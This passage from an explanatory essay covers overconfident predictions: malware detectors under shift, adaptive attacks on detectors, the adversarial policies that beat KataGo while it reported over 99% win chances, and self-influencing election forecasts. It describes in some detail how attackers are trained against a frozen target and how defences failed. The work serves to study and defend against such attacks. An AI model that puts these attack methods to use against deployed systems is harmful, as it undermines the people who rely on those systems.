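A detector that makes more mistakes could still be useful if it gave them low confidence scores, because analysts could check those cases, though not many of them. *DRMD* cites estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day on Google's app store and 80 manual reviews a day at an average company.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested 16 ways of measuring confidence, using ten Android malware detectors and some variants. Each detector received 400 new labels a month from July 2022 to December 2024, but still lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month. None of the 16 measures placed more than a third of a month's errors among its 400 least certain predictions.

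Some detectors were least reliable when they were most confident. About 8% of all predictions were wrong, but among the most confident 1%, the error rate was 13% for the detector with the highest F1 score and 16.8% for another method. Even with one of the best measures, 3.4% of the most confident 10% were wrong. Recalibration can't fix this, because the usual methods change the probabilities without changing their order.

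These results come mainly from one dataset. On two older datasets, detection stayed level or improved, but the confidence scores were not always reliable. In one case, F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while the confidence measure became worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) had somewhat more success with Windows malware in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*. They tested detectors on files that were mostly packed, with contents that stay compressed or scrambled until the files run. An existing method for rejecting doubtful predictions had an incorrect acceptance rate of 22.8%. Measuring doubt by the disagreement among several networks reduced the rate to 16%. Ordinary recalibration also reduced the number of wrong predictions accepted, so it is worth doing when software merely changes.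 Neither this study nor the one by Herzog and colleagues included an attacker trying to make the detector confident.

### Testing against attackers who know the defence

A defence can look excellent if researchers test it only on older attacks. In the invented example, the detector that caught 900 of 1,000 attacked inputs raised the success rate to 98.1%. If attackers then learn what it detects and get all 1,000 inputs past it, the rate falls back to 90.4%.

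*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors that seem to work against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. It therefore calls for testing with both standard attacks and attacks adapted to the defence. Attackers who know about a defence can still use every older method, so their best result is at least as good as it would be without that knowledge.

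Some defences seem strong only because they interfere with the tester's search for errors. For example, compressing a picture before classifying it hides how a small change to a pixel affects the final score, which a standard attack needs to know. An attacker who knows about the compression step can replace it with a smooth approximation and continue the search.

Obadinma and colleagues found that an attack can defeat a detector it was not designed to avoid. On CIFAR-100, one method for spotting attacked pictures was right 98% of the time against a standard attack, but only 50.5% of the time, no better than chance, against the overconfidence version of the same attack. When the attacker had full access to the network and used a different search method, the detector still caught most overconfidence attacks, with 90% accuracy, so testing in only one of these settings would have been misleading.

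Attackers can do without much of the knowledge that worst-case analyses assume they have. This weakens the objection, which Lowd and Meek made about spam, that it may be too pessimistic to assume attackers know everything. Obadinma and colleagues tested the ResNet on pictures altered to mislead the vision transformer, and the ResNet's calibration error still rose from 5.1% to between 10% and 20%, depending on the method.

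Malware research doesn't always test classifiers against attackers. Alharbi and Syed plan to use calibrated probabilities to decide which files investigators examine first, but their evaluation doesn't include deliberate manipulation. *More Is Never Less* (2026) tests a defence on 30 months of later apps. It also tests the defence against an attacker, measuring how much of the detected malware can be altered to pass as harmless.

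Testers can only try attacks that someone has thought of. Most attacks described here alter a single picture or file, but the people who beat a leading Go program found a whole strategy that it misjudged.

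## The Go program that was over 99% sure of games it lost

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won 97.3% of 1,000 games, although it loses to amateurs. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%.

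Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, and the captured stones are taken off the board.

### What KataGo's win estimate means

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo learns both by playing millions of games against itself. Training adjusts the value output towards the results of those games, so the value output estimates how often a player wins from this position when KataGo plays both sides.

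Before each move, KataGo also searches ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and each addition counts as one visit. To decide where to add the next position, it starts from the current position and, on its own turns, follows the move *c* from position *x* with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + *α* × *π*(*c*) × √(*S*(*x*) − 1) / (1 + *S*(*c*)).

Here *V*(*c*) is the average win estimate over the positions examined after *c*, *π*(*c*) is the policy output's probability for *c*, *S* is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards, and *α* is a constant. The first term favours moves with high win estimates, and the second favours moves the search has hardly examined. On the opponent's turns, KataGo subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest value, so the search models an opponent who evaluates positions with the same network.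 When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than about 128 search visits per move it plays better than any human. They gave it 4,096 visits per move in their main test.

### A program trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker to be what researchers call an adversarial policy, meaning a way of playing that makes a particular opponent perform badly.

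1. They froze KataGo, so that it could not learn from its defeats, and started the attacker as a small network with random settings.
2. The two programs played each other, and the attacker trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the attacker searched ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. This required the ability to run a copy of KataGo, but not access to the numbers inside the network.
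4. The attacker first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%, but it won only three (1.2%). On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

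Wang and colleagues used rules on which KataGo had trained and switched off its options for human-style play. Its losses were therefore more than a technicality, even though human players would agree to remove the attacker's stray stones before counting. The results were also predictable from the attacker's own network, which had trained on such games. The network's average estimate of the attacker's chance of winning was 98.6%, and the attacker won 98.8% of the games.

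A simple rule against early passing stopped this attacker completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another against the patched KataGo. The new attacker used a different method, which also worked against the unpatched version and produced the 97.3% result. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, an Nvidia graphics chip. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 days by the same measure, so the attacker needed no more than about 14% as much computing.

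The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no single scale of playing strength can describe all three results.

### The encircled group

The second attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large group that loops around and connects to itself, then capturing the whole loop. *Game analysis*, a page on the research project's website, follows one game in detail:

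- By move 9, the attacker's odd opening moves have taken KataGo's win estimate above 90%.
- From move 20, the attacker builds a small group in one quarter of the board that looks as good as dead.
- From move 74, it starts to surround the stones that KataGo has placed around that small group. This takes more than 100 moves.
- Until move 189, KataGo could save its loop and win by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere, and the loop is lost.

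The analyst, an expert player on the team, thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

Wu hypothesises that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and cannot detect when that information has gone all the way round a loop. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by changing the colour of one stone in a position from a real game. The change broke the loop without affecting the best moves or the safety of any group, yet the win estimates of many versions of KataGo changed dramatically. This shows that the loop affects the estimates, but not that double counting is the reason.

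### How confident KataGo was

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. If KataGo had estimated exactly 99% at some moment in each of the 1,000 test games, those forecasts would have been right 2.7% of the time. Their average log score, where lower is better, would have been 4.48, far worse than the 0.69 from forecasting 50% every time.

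Wang and colleagues measured the log score (which they call prediction loss) at each stage of the game and compared it with the score in games that KataGo played against itself. In games the attacker won, the score was worse than in self-play for most of the game. It approached the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end, and play often continues long after the decisive capture. The same network made much better forecasts when both players were KataGo, which rules out the explanation that its value output is simply bad at forecasting.

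In some games the estimate also swung wildly. One randomly selected game included this stretch:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |
| 273 | the attacker captures the group |

A calibrated forecast would be very unlikely to swing this much, by the same no-drift argument that underlies the basketball benchmark. If it stands at 99%, the probability that it later falls to 1% is at most 0.01/0.99, or one in 99, and the same limit applies to a rise from 1% to 99%. A fall from 91% to 1% has a probability of at most one in 11. The whole sequence therefore has a probability of at most about one in a billion. The attacker's own estimates in such games moved more slowly and were less extreme.

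### What more search changed

More search helped KataGo, but far less than one might expect, given that searching further should reveal an overlooked capture a few moves ahead.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Even losing 58% of games would be a terrible result for a program far stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so few people could use this defence even if it worked.

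For each of ten games that KataGo lost, an expert on the team also identified the last position from which it could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. The attacker in these games was less trained and had faced only modest amounts of search. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

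More visits help so little because the same network evaluates every position that the search adds. Until a line of search reaches the capture, the search is averaging many estimates that share one error. The attacker had also adapted to search. In games against KataGo with ten million visits, the fatal mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when KataGo searched much less, so KataGo had to look further ahead to find the capture.

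### Why self-play left the gap

Self-play seems like ideal preparation for an adaptive opponent, because both sides try to win and training tends to remove the weaknesses they find in each other. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Self-play corrects a misjudgement only if games reach the relevant positions and one side then punishes the mistake. Looped groups are rare in ordinary play. When one appears, both sides evaluate it with the same network, which misjudges it as safe, so the side that could capture it probably won't try. The group then survives, which seems to confirm that it was safe. Because KataGo's only opponent in self-play is itself, a 99% estimate can be accurate for games between two copies of KataGo and almost always wrong against someone who knows about the loop.

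Overconfidence may also have made KataGo easier to beat. An early, much weaker version often survived one form of the attack, apparently because it kept making defensive moves when it was far ahead. Later versions seemed more likely to leave a large lead undefended.

The same limit applies to honest opponents who are weaker than KataGo. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the head start was worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99% at the start of the third game.

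The first game had the same head start, so the estimate was presumably about as high before Shin lost it. One loss would prove little, but 观察者网 also cites a Korean newspaper as saying that KataGo had won overwhelmingly against professionals with this handicap. The 99% makes sense as the chance that a program as strong as KataGo would keep the lead, but it was much too high for a human. Shin won without the loop trick; by both accounts, his strategy was to avoid fights and protect the initial lead.

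### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the loop attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had stopped winning against KataGo with search and won only about 6% of games against KataGo without it. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still used a loop, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

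In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. The first was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The second defence was a new Go program, trained from scratch with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might miss the shape of a large loop, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

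The longer version of their paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), lists the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from. Its estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher than Wang and colleagues' estimate, which lowers the original attacker's compute from 14% to 10% of KataGo's.

| Program attacked | Attacker | Cost in GPU-days (share of target's cost) | Attacker's win rate (target's visits per move) |
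|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | original loop attack | 2,223 (10%) | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained loop attack | 3,378 (13%) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 1,865 (6%) | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained loop attack | 4,476 (13%) | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger loop | 3,671 (9%) | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
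| KataGo after nine rounds | last attacker in the series | 7,337 (26%) | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | new attacker, "atari" | 1,401 (5%) | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | new attacker, "stall" | 2,434 (9%) | 91% (512) |
| Vision transformer | retrained loop attack | 2,632 (467%) | 78% (65,536) |

A copy of the target would take as much compute to train as the target did, and it would win half its games against the target. An attacker that wins 75% of its games with 9% of that compute must therefore be exploiting a weakness and not just playing better Go.

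The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a loop. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. According to a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, this rule makes no difference in the overwhelming majority of positions, and the network's predictions don't account for it in this one. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search fixes it more easily than it fixes the loop. Like the loop, this situation rarely matters in self-play.

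After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against, usually losing only a few percent of games. Each new attacker still succeeded with another variation on the loop. Human players find the variations about equally easy to deal with, but the network did not apply what it learned from one to the next. The defensive training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the version that had gone through all nine rounds.

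The 467% in the last row is high mainly because the vision transformer had so little training (563 GPU-days), not because it resisted attack well. Adapting the original attacker took only about 409 additional GPU-days of training. Even without adaptation, that attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits against a design it had not trained against, which is evidence against the theory that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause, but they reached this view by elimination and did not test another way of training.

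### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo has improved considerably since these tests. The first in a series of larger networks is dated 2 May 2024 in the update log on KataGo's training website, but the May 2024 version that Tseng and colleagues attacked belonged to the older series of smaller networks. Two more strong networks followed in March and April 2026, and the second is now the highest-rated. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo has since released networks based on transformers and that these make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

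The log includes no test of these networks against newly trained attackers. KataGo's ratings can't replace such a test because they come only from games between KataGo networks. According to the website, this may inflate the ratings slightly, but the larger problem here is that no opponent in the rating pool is trained to exploit KataGo's blind spots.

The move to transformers is not strong evidence either way. The earlier vision transformer was vulnerable, but it was weaker than KataGo and had little training. Tseng and colleagues also cite a hybrid of the two designs that coped better with known loop positions but still misjudged some. The newest networks may well resist every published attack, but no one knows whether they would resist an attacker trained against them, and given the record so far, it would be unwise to assume they would.

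### Dearer attacks and the case for treating Go as special

Attacks on these programs have become harder. An early form of the attacker was winning 65% of games against the 2022 version after 750 GPU-days. The attacker that won 65% against the December 2023 version had used 4,476, about six times as much. Wang and colleagues suggested that with enough training of this kind, KataGo might eventually take too much computing to exploit.

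However, the trend is not steady. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version took less computing to train than the one before it and won more often, even though KataGo had trained on more examples of the attack by then. The computing used to train KataGo had also nearly doubled since 2022, so the attacker's computing was a slightly smaller share of KataGo's than at the start. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could train against.

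An attack can also be easier to use than to discover. An expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games and learned to play the loop attack himself. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on a public server, and won again after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero, a Go program the attacker had never trained against. Human experts can reproduce several of the later attacks too.

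Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues see Go as a favourable case for defence, because the programs are far above human level, each turn allows only a limited set of moves, and every training game is already a contest. Both views could be right, since an attacker in Go has few options, but a large group's survival can depend on a shape that spans much of the board and hardly ever occurs.

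The evidence from Go is also narrower than the number of defeated programs suggests. People have used loop attacks against at least five other leading Go programs, but most or all of them share KataGo's general training method. An earlier study, which Tseng and colleagues cite, found adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots that had also learned by self-play, but those robots were below human level. Programs for poker and the board game Stratego use training methods that aim more directly at strategies nobody can exploit. Both teams suggest trying such methods in Go but have not done so.

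The results therefore show that a program can play millions of games against a superhuman opponent and still have a flaw this severe, but not that every strong program has one. Users would have had almost no warning of the flaw from KataGo's win estimate. A user can reasonably rely on a 99% estimate from KataGo when two strong programs play ordinary Go. If the opponent may have studied KataGo, the user needs evidence from games against people or programs that were trying to beat it.

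## Election forecasts that may change the result they predict

Before the US presidential election of November 2016, statistical forecasters gave the Democrat, Hillary Clinton, a 70% to 99% chance of beating Donald Trump, according to the politics site Good Authority. The final forecasts were 71.4% from FiveThirtyEight, run by the statistician Nate Silver, and 85% from the New York Times, according to iMediaEthics. After Clinton lost, she said people had apologised to her for not voting because they had thought she didn't need their votes.

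Voters can read an election forecast and act on it before the election, whereas KataGo's win estimate does not change the position on the board. Some people therefore suspect that the forecasts helped cause the result that forecasters had considered unlikely.

### How a small lead becomes 99%

The failed forecasts may simply have underestimated the error in the polls. To turn polls into a win probability, a forecaster compares the candidate's lead with its likely error. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, gives the example of a candidate expected to get 52% of the two-party vote, with a standard error of two percentage points. That is one standard error above a tie, which gives an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. If the forecaster assumes a standard error of one point, the same polls imply a 97.7% chance.

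*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) cites research showing that the total error in polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report. A forecaster who allowed only for sampling error and gave a candidate a 99% chance of winning should have given about 88%. Polls also tend to miss in the same direction, so averaging them removes less error than it seems to. Westwood and colleagues think this is why so many forecasters put Clinton's chances above 90%.

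Past elections can't settle how good such forecasts are. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to provide enough data. By the rule of three, supporting a 99% forecast would take 300 independent elections without a failure, or 1,200 years of presidential elections.

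### Experiments on belief and turnout

In a standard theory of turnout, a person votes if *P* × *B* + *D* > *C*, where *P* is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit of winning, *D* is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and *C* is the time and trouble of voting. A forecast that makes the result look settled lowers *P*.

Westwood and colleagues first tested whether win probabilities make a race look more settled than vote shares do. They showed 4,151 Americans an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared the respondent's views. Some people saw A's projected vote share, between 45% and 55%. Others saw the equivalent chance of winning, between 13% and 87%, and a third group saw both. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw only the win probability were on average seven points more certain who would win than those who saw only the vote share. The average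 answers at the top of the range were as follows.

| Forecast shown | Expected vote share for A | Estimated chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Silver objected that the experiment showed people to be underconfident, and the last column supports him, since people who saw 87% reported only about 70%. But they also expected a landslide. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that people might discount the probability and still think the race wasn't close. The win-probability format gave people a better idea of A's chances but a much worse idea of the margin. The experiment can't show which of these beliefs affects turnout, because about 93% of respondents said they would vote whatever they saw.

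The second experiment therefore charged participants $1 to vote. The 1,171 participants each started with $15 and played five rounds of an election game. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a win probability, which the researchers had drawn at random. A win probability 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9 points.

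A vote in this game was worth its cost only if it had at least a 25% chance of deciding the result. Players did not seem to calculate that chance. In a follow-up with 238 people, telling players that their group had about 32 members rather than about 512 made no detectable difference. They apparently voted less when the result looked settled, regardless of group size.

Vote shares had no detectable effect, but this is not strong evidence that they have none. The estimated coefficients were similar (−0.17 for win probability and −0.13 for vote share), and the vote shares stayed within ten points of 50%, which made any effect harder to detect. Vote shares also vary much less than win probabilities in real elections.

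The game also says little about near-certain favourites. Some players saw a 1% chance for their own team, but nobody saw more than 90%.

### Whether forecasts have changed a real result

Lower turnout changes who wins only if it affects one side more than the other. Westwood and colleagues found no sign of such a difference in the game. Their argument that forecasts hurt Clinton depends on Democrats having seen them more often and been more reassured by them. The audiences of the main forecasting sites leaned left, and more than 30% of Democrats in a large national survey expected Clinton to win comfortably. In surveys going back to 1952, people who expected a comfortable win for either side were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but this is a correlation, and these people may differ from other voters in other ways.

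A small drop in turnout among Clinton's supporters alone would have been enough to change the result. She lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, and winning all three would have made her president. If we ignore minor candidates, she could have lost Wisconsin because about 1.6% of her potential voters stayed home while all of Trump's voted. Gelman supposes that people who follow forecasts become 5% less likely to vote and that two-thirds of them are Democrats. If one voter in five follows forecasts, Clinton's net loss is about 0.33 votes per 100, which is more than her losing margin in Michigan but less than in the other two states.

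Other studies disagree about whether turnout responds to perceived closeness at all:

- Urminsky and Shen, whose work Gelman reviews, also found that win probabilities lead people to expect larger margins. They found no significant effect on voting intentions, even after pooling four studies with 854 people (*p* = 0.13). That sample is too small to rule out an effect that would matter in a close state.
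- Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters different polls before the 2010 elections for state governors. The polls changed what people believed about closeness but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship.
- Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, found the opposite in seven states. Turnout rose when a telephone message described similar contests as decided by few votes, and it rose by more than after an ordinary reminder.
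- Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, used daily counts of postal votes in Geneva during Swiss referendums. Turnout rose sharply just after the release of a close poll, and the side that was behind gained vote share.

The Swiss study is the strongest evidence that information about how close a vote is affects real votes. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that the effects could reverse important results in plausible scenarios, but they studied polls rather than forecasts and did not observe such a reversal.

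In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues came closer to the conditions of 2016 by showing people live win probabilities for governors' races during the 2022 campaign. The way they drew the forecast slightly affected how likely people said they were to vote. They didn't ask about voting intentions before showing the forecasts, so they couldn't measure whether seeing one changed those intentions. In about 9% of written responses, people said that seeing their own candidate ahead could discourage voting, and in 7% they said it could encourage it.

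Nobody has shown that a published win probability changed who won a real election. Messing, one of the three researchers behind the voting game, wrote in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* that their work can't definitively establish whether forecasts played a decisive role in 2016. Gelman says he doesn't know whether such forecasts can swing an election.

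Forecasts could also affect elections through people with more influence than a single voter. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said his certainty that Clinton would win was part of why he told Congress, shortly before the election, that the bureau was looking again at her emails. Confidence that she would win reportedly also contributed to the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference. In both cases, though, officials could have got that belief from ordinary polls and news coverage.

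Traders may respond faster. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, partial counts skewed FiveThirtyEight's live model, which briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The Republican price on PredictIt, a betting market, rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped. The traders may have misread the same counts. But if they were following the model, the market price was not an independent check on it.

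### Finding a forecast that stays correct

Suppose that announcing a probability *p* makes the true chance *f*(*p*). The forecast is then correct only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that *p* is a fixed point of *f*. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites two 1954 papers for this idea, one by Herbert Simon and the other by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. The 1954 papers showed that a public forecast about people can be correct even if they react to it, because the forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance.

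Take the invented response

*f*(*p*) = 0.995 − 0.3*p*.

If the forecaster announces 99%, the true chance falls to 69.8%. Announcing 69.8% instead raises it to 78.6%. The only forecast that matches the true chance it produces is 0.995/1.3, or about 76.5%. If the forecaster keeps announcing the latest true chance and voters react only to the newest figure, the announcements converge on 76.5%, because each error is 30% the size of the one before.

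A correct forecast exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast can't make the true chance jump. The true chance is at least the forecast when *p* = 0 and at most the forecast when *p* = 1, so the two must be equal at some *p* from 0 to 1. A more general theorem covers forecasts with many possible outcomes.

The correct forecast may be far from certain even if the forecaster's private estimate is 99%. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning falls by 0.3 percentage points for each point added to the published forecast. The chance can't be above 100% even when the forecast is zero, so no correct forecast can exceed 1/1.3, or 77%. A forecast of 99% can be correct only if the chance falls by no more than about 0.01 points for each point added.

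The slope of −0.3 is probably too steep for a real election. If a candidate had an expected vote share of 52% and a 99% chance of winning, that chance would fall to 69.8% only if about 6% of the candidate's supporters stayed at home while all the opponent's supporters voted. But even if only 1% stayed at home, the chance of an upset would rise from 1% to 2.1%.

If voters' behavior changes abruptly when the forecast reaches a certain level, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a candidate's supporters relax only when the forecast reaches 90%, which lowers the candidate's true chance of winning from 99% to 60%. Every forecast below 90% is too low, and every forecast of 90% or more is too high. More polling wouldn't help, because the forecaster already knows exactly how voters will respond.

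There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high figure withdraw their money, so that

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. A newspaper that always published 90% would have a perfect reliability table, but a run on the bank would be nine times as likely as if the newspaper published 10%.

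### Accurate forecasts that lead to bad outcomes

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is called performative because saying it is the act of apologising. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

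Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, discuss a hospital model that predicts death. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Suppose such a model gives 100 patients a 99% chance of dying, although ten of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 and they die, the record appears to support the 99% prediction and doesn't show that ten of the deaths were avoidable.

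The other model predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Staff give extra care to those at high risk, and some then stay well. The better this care works, the less accurate the forecasts look, so an analyst who judged the two models only by calibration would prefer the one that contributed to deaths. Some American school districts use predictions in the same way, to help pupils who are at risk of not graduating.

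An analyst can't tell from a reliability table whether a forecast does good. That requires comparing what happens with and without the forecast, for example by withholding it from a random group.

### Why proper scoring rules fail

A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that honesty pays once the forecast affects the outcome. The expected Brier score is then

*f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) + (*p* − *f*(*p*))².

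The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can now reduce it by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 1. The second term is the penalty for inaccuracy. With the response *f*(*p*) = 0.995 − 0.3*p*, the scores are as follows.

| Announced | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69.8% | 0.2961 |
| 76.5% (the correct forecast) | 76.5% | 0.1796 |
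| 71.6% (the best score) | 78.0% | 0.1756 |

Announcing 71.6% worries some supporters into voting, which makes the win more likely. The likelier win reduces the first term by 0.0082, while the forecast's inaccuracy adds a penalty of only 0.0042. In Perdomo's terms, the 71.6% forecast is performatively optimal and the 76.5% forecast is performatively stable, like a fraud model that retraining leaves unchanged.

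Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows how large the error is. At the best-scoring forecast, unless it is exactly 0 or 1,

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − ½),

where *f*′(*p*) is the slope of the response. The error therefore grows with the forecaster's influence and with the distance from 50%, which is bad news for near-certain forecasts.

If people's responses make a forecast come true, the error is overconfidence. Suppose *f*(*p*) = 0.842 + 0.1*p*, so that raising the forecast by ten points raises the true chance by one. The only correct forecast is 93.6%, but the best Brier score comes from announcing 99%, which makes the true chance 94.1%. The event then fails to happen almost six times as often as the forecast implies. In the bank-run example, a correct forecast scores 0.09 at best, while announcing a run with 100% certainty makes the chance of a run 94.6% and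 scores 0.054.

Switching to another standard scoring rule does not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, the outcome can respond to the forecast in such a way that the only correct forecast doesn't get the best score. For smooth responses drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct unless it is at the edge of the range.

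Simulations with the Brier score and two outcomes produced errors as large as the theory allows for slopes of up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.3, that means an error of up to 15 percentage points. Across 948 simulated random responses with five outcomes, the average error was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps. Two probabilities that are each about seven points off would give that figure. The responses were artificial, so these results show that large errors are possible but don't measure how common they are in practice.

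For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows the maximum slope can build a proper score that makes the error as small as they like. Such a score penalizes mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With a slope of up to 0.3 and a permitted error of about 0.7 points, one such score penalizes a small mistake near 67% about 34 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Cutting the permitted error by a factor of ten raises that ratio above a million billion. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

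Another approach is repeated retraining. It can settle on a fixed point here, as it can on a stable fraud model, if the forecaster gets no credit for making outcomes more predictable. Something similar happens in a prediction market if every trader is small, because nobody can gain much by steering the event. The fixed point depends on where the process starts, so it might still be the 90% chance of a bank run.

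### Conditional forecasts and new scores

Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting what will happen under each possible response. Suppose a forecast above 50% that Covid cases will surge makes a government impose social distancing, which prevents the surge. With a lower forecast, the government does nothing and cases surge. Any single probability would therefore be wrong, but a forecaster could correctly predict few cases with distancing and many without it. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures for several levels of pollution, and a bank could state the risk of default at each interest rate.

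This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it names and no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call the forecast and the outcome "separated" in that case. They also prove that, without separation, knowing only which variables influence which others isn't enough to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

Separation is plausible for a single government decision but much harder in an election. A forecaster could give a 99% chance of winning if Democratic turnout is high and 55% if it is low. But the forecast might also affect donations, campaign visits and the decisions of officials such as Comey, and each would need its own condition. A reader who wants to know who will win would still need to know how likely each combination of conditions is, which again depends on the forecast.

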